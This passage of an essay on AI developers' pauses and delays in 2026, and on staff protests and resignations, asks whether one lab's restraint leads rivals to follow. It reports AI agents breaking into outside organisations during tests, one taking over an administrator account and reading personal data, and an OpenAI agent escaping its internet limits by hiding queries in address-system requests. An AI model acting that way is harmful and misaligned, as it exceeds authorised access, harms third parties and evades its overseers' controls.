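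Moral jiu-jitsu is also less likely to help a company than it was to help Gandhi's followers. It works when an opponent visibly mistreats people who do not fight back. A rival that keeps training its models is not mistreating the company that has stopped, so reporters have no mistreatment to describe.

A developer's staff have far more power over it than a competitor does, if enough of them act together. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and can recruit and train 50 a month. It could replace 20 who leave in less than two weeks, but replacing 600 who leave at once would take a year.

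OpenAI's employees put this kind of pressure on the board in November 2023, after it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within five days. The board could not run the company without its staff. But the employees wanted to restore their chief executive, not to slow down AI, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. A strike against development would require them to give up much more.

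As models take over more of the research, a developer will need fewer people, and staff may lose their power to stop it by refusing to work. According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, although people were still better at deciding which experiments to run. On Sharp's theory, staff who may one day want to refuse should do so while the company still needs them.

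### Hunger strikes and marches

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist with a background in climate protest, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that he called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop at once and repair the harm they had done. He took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Days after he began, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, started a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. The strikes received wide press coverage, but neither company responded.

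Trazzi later led marches for conditional restraint, a more modest demand than the unilateral restraint Reichstadter had asked of Anthropic. According to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), about 400 people marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July 2026. They asked the head of every major laboratory to commit publicly to a pause if every other major laboratory credibly did the same. Trazzi explained that the companies "can't stop the race, unless other people stop".

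A conditional promise is easier to win because a company gives up nothing unless all the others agree. When an interviewer asked about a collective pause in January 2026, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answered, "I think so." For the same reason, the promise achieves little until someone has the power to bring the companies together.

In November 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a new hunger strike outside Anthropic. He named eight conditions, any one of which would end it. Anthropic could, for example:

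- put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products
- halt all AI research, development and training, and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for an AI treaty between two countries.

The strike would also end if a treaty were ratified, or if California or the federal government ordered a halt to recursive self-improvement. The other conditions included a decline in his health and a decision that he could use his time better elsewhere.

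Agreeing to the warning label would probably be what Sharp calls accommodation, because Anthropic could do it without changing its plans and had already told investors in its prospectus that AI might end humanity. The usual reply to the larger demand, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, is that if one laboratory stops using AI to improve AI, another will continue. The protesters answer that countries need a treaty, which is why Callender wants Anthropic's money as well as its restraint.

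Callender was on the eighth day of his strike when Anthropic announced the delay to its next model. The delay met none of his conditions, and he was still there two days later (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*). Nothing suggests that he influenced the delay, which Anthropic had probably begun to plan before he arrived.

Anthropic does not depend on a hunger striker, so a fast can succeed only by persuading people the company does depend on. Gandhi wrote in 1924 that one cannot fast against a tyrant, and that a fast should aim to reform someone who cares about the person fasting. By that standard, the most promising audience is Anthropic's staff, some of whom share the strikers' fears.

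### Resignations

Employees can withhold work that a developer needs, but most of those who have resigned over safety did so one at a time. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* lists several of them. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, left in 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026 and wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to act on one's values. Some of those who left kept working in the field. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI who left at about the same time, started another AI company.

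One of the resignations did produce something like jiu-jitsu, because OpenAI's attempt to punish criticism did it more harm than the criticism had. Daniel Kokotajlo left the company in 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising it, although he expected to lose his shares. When journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released other former employees from theirs.

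Jacob Coxon's resignation attracted the most attention. Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" in September 2026 and left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares. Giving up the shares made his warning harder to dismiss as publicity. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that, unlike after earlier resignations, important staff still at the company publicly agreed with him.

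Coxon did not expect his own departure to be enough and, in Sharp's terms, was trying to turn an individual refusal into an organised one. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he urged researchers at all the companies to "call for different conditions" and suggested formal agreements between rivals or a temporary ban on some kinds of progress.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

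"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter in which employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta called for an international framework, came closest to organised action. But it was not a strike, because the signatories did not say they would stop work if the US government refused. They were hardly defying their managers either, since Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

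The letter calls for a common rule. Zvi explains in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that it calls for the ability to slow development later, not for a pause now.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Zvi quotes, disagrees with the signatories that no company can slow down alone. He thinks the danger is so great that it is no longer rational for anyone to work on making frontier models more capable, even if others continue. He adds that each person or laboratory that stops makes it easier for others to follow. Zvi was not yet convinced, but he was much less sure that Irving was wrong than he had been two weeks earlier, before he knew how OpenAI's agents had come to attack another company.

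The signatories could test Irving's claim without anyone having to go first. Each could promise to stop work on a given date if, say, 500 others at the same company had made the same promise. Nobody would risk their job unless enough others had joined, and managers would learn how many people were prepared to refuse.

### The objection that such tactics backfire

Some people who take the danger seriously think most forms of nonviolent resistance are counterproductive unless a large social movement already supports them. A few protesters may make a cause look eccentric, and a few resignations may leave a developer with less cautious staff. They also argue that AI research does not depend on any particular group, because if a company closed, other laboratories would hire its researchers, and people in related fields could retrain.

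Their opponents reply that few people can do the hardest work. They also say the aim is to persuade researchers to leave the field, not to move to another company. But they concede that delay works only while important secrets remain. Once many organisations know how to build a dangerous system and can afford to, one group's refusal changes little.

The research on civil resistance cannot settle this dispute because it leaves out most small movements that failed. It does suggest that larger movements are more likely to succeed. Chenoweth found that hardly any campaign had failed after 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. In the United States that would be about 12 million people, or 30,000 times as many as marched in July. A movement against AI development might need far fewer people if they worked at the AI companies, because several hundred researchers can withhold more from their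 company than a large crowd outside can. But the movement would need such researchers at every frontier company, or the work would move to the companies where it had none.

### Refusing to take part in a wrong

People may also refuse because they think taking part is wrong, whether or not refusing changes anything. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. He left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its effort.

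Rotblat wrote in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that other scientists shared his worries but stayed on the project. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives, and some feared for their careers. His colleagues heard only that he was anxious about his wife in Poland, so his departure could not set an example. The project tested a bomb the July after he left. Rotblat had far more influence later, when he helped found the Pugwash conferences. They brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with him.

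His departure did not lower the risk from nuclear weapons, and critics usually say that such refusals ease one person's conscience but leave everyone else in the same danger. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a harder case, in which George, a chemist who objects to chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work more eagerly. If only the results matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning ignored people's special responsibility for their own actions.

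Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* quotes Reichstadter making a different moral claim, that AI companies have no right to endanger his life and his family's. On this view, the companies wrong the people they put at risk, and the researcher's conscience is secondary. A company cannot excuse that wrong by saying that a competitor would have endangered those people anyway, just as a hired killer cannot excuse a murder by saying that the client would have hired someone else.

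The argument that someone else will do the work does not by itself justify taking part. If a replacement would do the same work equally well, taking part makes nobody safer, and someone who thinks the work is wrong has no public-spirited reason to stay. To justify staying, a person or company must claim to do the work more safely than a replacement would.

Many people at AI companies do claim this. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July letter, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at about 40%. Someone who believes that can stay in good conscience only if they think their presence lowers the risk. If a careful developer's departure would raise the chance of extinction from 50% to 60%, as in Carlsmith's example of a race, then leaving to avoid complicity would expose everyone else to ten percentage points more risk without their consent.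 If its departure would leave the chance unchanged, the developer can't use this argument to justify continuing.

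## What AI developers have held back, and what their rivals did

A careful developer that stays in the race usually says that rivals would take its place if it stopped. AI developers have held back models or paused training several times since 2019, and these cases provide some evidence for testing that claim. The relevant facts in each case are what the company held back, for how long, what it lost by doing so, and what its rivals did next.

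### GPT-2 and the first chatbots

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because the company worried that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Jack Clark's policy team decided to hold the model back, and Dario Amodei led the researchers who built it. Both men later helped found Anthropic.

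The delay did OpenAI little harm, because it had no products to sell, though some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity. In August 2019, six months into OpenAI's nine-month delay in releasing its full model, two recent graduates of Brown University released a similar model of the same size, using about $50,000 of computing power. The software company Salesforce released a slightly larger one in September. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, which may mean that the delay helped or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

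Google held back its chatbots for about three years. It described one called Meena in January 2020 and a more capable one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but did not release either to the general public, partly because they could give false or offensive answers. Two of the engineers who built them, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which released a chatbot to the public in September 2022.

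Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *The New York Times* later reported that OpenAI's executives had hurried to release it, partly because they feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, Google had opened its chatbot Bard to the public and Anthropic had released Claude.

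Google lost its chance to be first in a market it had helped to create. In 2024 it reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI that brought Shazeer and De Freitas back. Google's experience is the clearest case of replacement in AI so far, because engineers left to build the product elsewhere and a competitor won the customers. But it is poor evidence on whether one developer's restraint leads others to hold back. Neither Google nor Anthropic had asked others to do so, and Anthropic explained its restraint to the public only when it was ending. OpenAI's executives evidently did not know that their rivals were in no hurry.

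### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find thousands of unrepaired security holes across every major operating system and browser. It gave the model to about 40 companies instead of selling it to the public. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, estimates that holding Mythos back from February to June probably used up much of the company's lead, but nobody outside the company has checked this.

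Tech Trenches reports that, despite the restriction, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos through a contractor on the day of the announcement. Each company that receives a model early can help repair software, but it also gives outsiders another possible route to the model. Anthropic could still use the model itself, so the restriction slowed its research less than its sales.

Rivals have since also limited initial access to some of their models. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first. OpenAI did this with its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of that month and restricted initial access to it.

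Anthropic's example may have made this easier, but OpenAI had its own reason, since it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of risk in its Preparedness Framework. A company that fears its model will help hackers has good reason to limit access whether or not others have. Limiting access is also a much smaller sacrifice than not building the model, and there is no sign that OpenAI or Google stopped building more capable models because Anthropic had withheld Mythos.

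### OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's summer halts

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* in September.

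Astra began to reach customers on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement, so the pause seems to have delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than months. It may also have helped the company keep researchers. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI, although it had usually been the more cautious of the two companies in public. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had published a 186-page report concluding that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it kept to the safeguards the report described. It maintained this position afterwards.

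Anthropic did halt some work that summer, but for a different reason. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company reviewed 141,000 test runs and disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* adds details from Anthropic's October prospectus. An error during tests with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, and four models had reached real computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One of them found a stored password, took over an administrator's account and read someone's personal data.

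Anthropic suspended some security tests of unreleased models and paused reinforcement learning in its riskier training settings. On 31 August it described these halts as lasting several weeks. They addressed faults Anthropic had found in its own tests, so there is little reason to see them as a response to OpenAI's pause.

### A pledge that a rival matched

On 11 September Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals at a meeting of OpenAI's staff. The next day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps:

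1. AI companies admit embedded evaluators.
2. Democratic governments and the industry work together to control the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks cooperation with China on AI safety but keeps its export controls.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Altman publicly agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and supported access for independent evaluators. He also pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that "Dario is right".

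Amodei writes that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. He adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed on 29 September, recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

The exchange fits Osgood's scheme of small steps, but evaluators alone do not slow anything down. Altman had also been considering a much larger step before Amodei's essay appeared, so Anthropic's pledge may have influenced what OpenAI promised more than its willingness to make a promise.

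Altman raised the idea of a coordinated pause, but none took place that autumn. In the same week, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power, rather than for safety reasons. A developer short of computing power gives up less by postponing other work, which makes its restraint harder to interpret.

### OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

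On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around the limits on its internet access, according to the *Beijing News* article *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026). The agent had to identify the author of a blog post, and ordinary searches had failed. It found that it could hide questions in requests to the internet's address system, which passed them to an outside chatbot and returned the answers. It tested the method by asking for the capital of France.

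OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but the training run did not shut down automatically as planned. Staff were unsure whether to stop it and took two and a half hours to do so. Later that week OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other use of them that involved tools. It said it would resume training once it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

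OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they give no figure. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it still had a lot of safety work to do.

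OpenAI's rivals carried on during its pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an independent index of coding agents. These details come from *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by the partisan website Freedom Bunker, so they may be unreliable. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Both companies could gain from OpenAI's pause without deliberately exploiting it, because customers who wanted the newest model could now buy it elsewhere.

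### Restraint after an incident and restraint by choice

These halts differ in how much choice the company had. The table compares the main episodes of 2026.

| Episode | What prompted it | Could the company have carried on? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos | The model's skill at hacking | Yes, but with a risk of serious attacks on its customers and others |
| OpenAI's August pause | The attack on Hugging Face, and Astra's possible "critical" rating | Only by ignoring its own framework |
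| Anthropic's summer halts | Its models had entered outside systems during tests | Only with tests it knew to be faulty |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent had reached an outside chatbot during training | Only with controls it knew to be faulty |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Yes, by releasing a model with a known fault |
| Anthropic's November delay | A higher standard that the company set for itself | Yes |

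A company that pauses after an incident is often doing what any business would do with faulty equipment, so its pause is weak evidence that it would accept a loss to reduce a danger that has not yet appeared. Rivals also have less reason to follow, because they can tell themselves the fault was someone else's. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* contrasts OpenAI's pause, which followed a breach, with Anthropic's decision in November, which Amodei said did not follow one.

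But incidents do not force companies to stop. Models from Google and Meta also broke into other companies' systems during tests, yet OpenAI's halt is the only one in KTVU's list of the year's incidents. Google disclosed its case in September, four months after it happened, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. OpenAI could have fixed its network controls and continued training, as many companies would have.

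The distinction also matters less for safety than for signalling. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote on X that the August pause could be a guide for the future. In her view, pacing the frontier means that developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or necessity. Six weeks of repairs may remove as much hazard after an incident as before one, and staff then have a better idea of what to repair.

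### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. Anthropic had decided that these models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. Amodei wrote that the decision was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred.

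The company had in fact disclosed a delay five weeks earlier. Its prospectus of 26 October told investors that it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining of a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay, and the timing and purpose fit. The announcement in November added the dates, the work on alignment and four other measures:

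- Anthropic put off the general release of new frontier models, though only some of them according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.
- It will wait 14 days before a new frontier model helps to make later ones more capable.
- It is moving staff to safety work, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur.
- It built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, repaired more than 18,000 security faults in its own systems and began replacing other companies' software with its own.

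Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect much of Anthropic's work, including smaller research projects and sales of current models. Safety research on a new model can begin as soon as the company approves it for internal use.

#### The cost of the delay

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as writing that holding back launches, both inside the company and to customers, had caused "costly delays". He did not give a figure. How much progress a delay loses depends on how fast the company was moving.

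METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between 12 August and 29 October. It reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI. At twice the pace, a full stop of six weeks would give up as much progress as a 12-week stop would have a year earlier. Across METR's range, the equivalent is about eight to 18 weeks.

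METR's estimate is the best outside evidence on how fast a frontier company is progressing, but it has weaknesses. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR called its interviews with staff very hard to interpret. Well-specified tasks also leave out much of what customers and researchers want from a model. The study period included part of the summer when Anthropic halted some of its training and tests, so those halts were evidently too small to prevent a large increase over the year.

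The 14-day wait delays research by much less than 14 days, because staff can still use the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research 20% faster. Staff would then need about 11.7 days (14/1.2) with the new model to do what takes 14 days with the old one, so the wait loses them about 2.3 days. On the same assumption, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would lose them 10 to 15 days. The loss grows as models improve. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day wait would lose seven days, and the wait Amodei proposes would lose 30 to 45.

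#### Doubts about the delay

Outsiders cannot see a training run, so some doubt that much has changed. Archimedes, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on the later stages of training anyway. If so, the company would give up almost nothing by delaying. Another reader, Jacob Young, replies that employees would expose such a public deception.

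The prospectus is better evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic invented the delay. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scathing about the announcement, accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But the prospectus does not show whether the original date was realistic or how heavily the computers have been used since.

The prospectus also limits what Anthropic promised. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), called thezvi in earlier sections, concludes that the company would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would pace the frontier only if the whole industry did. He adds that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The November delay went somewhat further than he expected because Anthropic slowed down alone, but it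 only postpones that plan.

### How others responded in November and December

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. In it, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future. They asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment but did not announce a new pause.

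Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that a developer that slows down wants others to do the same, but without shared standards it cannot know whether they have. OpenAI therefore proposed a common measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between eight equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI promised to publish its own figures, even though competitors could learn from them.

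This is another small first step, and Amodei welcomed it. Its usefulness is uncertain because outsiders cannot check the figures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that they are hard to compare between developers and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could halt pretraining, keep its models' perplexity constant and still make them much more capable.

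Pachocki had presented the idea on 22 November, so OpenAI did not devise it in reply to Amodei. The two companies also disagree about who should decide. Amodei wants a law, while Altman and Brockman rely on an agreement between developers and do not say who would enforce it.

Google released the last of its four Gemini 4 models 12 days before Amodei's later essay, so the releases cannot have been a reaction to it, although some observers cited them as Google's answer to Anthropic. Google did keep releasing models after Amodei's first essay and OpenAI's pause in September, which suggests that neither led it to change course.

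The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares that day does not show that investors thought restraint would cost the company nothing. They had been able to read about the delay in the prospectus since October, so the share price probably already reflected any loss they expected from it. The company's value had also fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion, so the shares had room to recover.

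Press coverage up to 3 December describes no rival that postponed its own training in response.

### Who followed whom

The record so far shows companies following one another in cheap measures and continuing separately when restraint is expensive.

| Measure | What it costs the company | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting embedded evaluators | Staff time and some risk to secrets | OpenAI pledged the same, and six companies signed an accord with similar aims |
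| Releasing a model to selected customers first | Some months of sales | OpenAI and Google did so with later models |
| Publishing perplexity figures | Some information useful to competitors | Amodei welcomed it, but nobody is known to have matched it |
| Pausing or delaying training | Weeks of progress and perhaps part of a lead | Nobody is known to have slowed for this reason |

Anthropic's delay is the best candidate for a pause prompted by another developer's. OpenAI paused in late September, and a month later Anthropic told investors that it had recently decided to delay. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, observes that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic has now chosen to slow down. If so, Anthropic risked less by delaying, because its closest American rival had also slowed down. He also thinks that Chinese developers had started to fall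 behind as American companies made their models harder to copy.

Nothing Amodei has written supports this explanation, and he gives security and alignment as his reasons. But a rival's pause can put a company at less of a disadvantage if it pauses too, even if it doesn't intend to follow the rival. This kind of response is easy to miss because the second company has good reason to present its restraint as its own idea.

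Even if a rival did decide to slow down, its releases would not show it for some time. If pretraining takes three months and later training and testing take two more, a model released in November began training in June. Google's autumn releases therefore reveal little about whether it became more cautious in September, and its spring 2027 releases will be better evidence. Training start dates would reveal a change sooner, but companies keep them secret.

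A small change in a developer's pace would be hard to detect. After 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's data, METR could estimate only that the company's speed had risen by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. If Google slowed by a tenth to follow Anthropic's example, outsiders could not tell from its products.

It is also impossible to observe what rivals would have done if Anthropic had begun pretraining in November. They may have worked faster because they saw a chance to overtake Anthropic, or they may have changed nothing. Rivals' silence in the three days after the announcement is consistent with either response, or with their still deciding. OpenAI's pauses in August and September are slightly better tests because rivals had more time to respond, but those pauses followed failures that other companies could blame on OpenAI's own controls.

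The early cases have clearer results. Developers copied GPT-2 in six months, and OpenAI took the chatbot market from companies that had built chatbots first. Both cases show that rivals will supply a product that someone else withholds, at least when they see little danger in it. By autumn 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly calling the danger serious, which gives restraint a better chance than it had in 2019 or 2022. If Anthropic extends its delay past January while its rivals carry on, it will give up more, and rivals will have had longer to respond.
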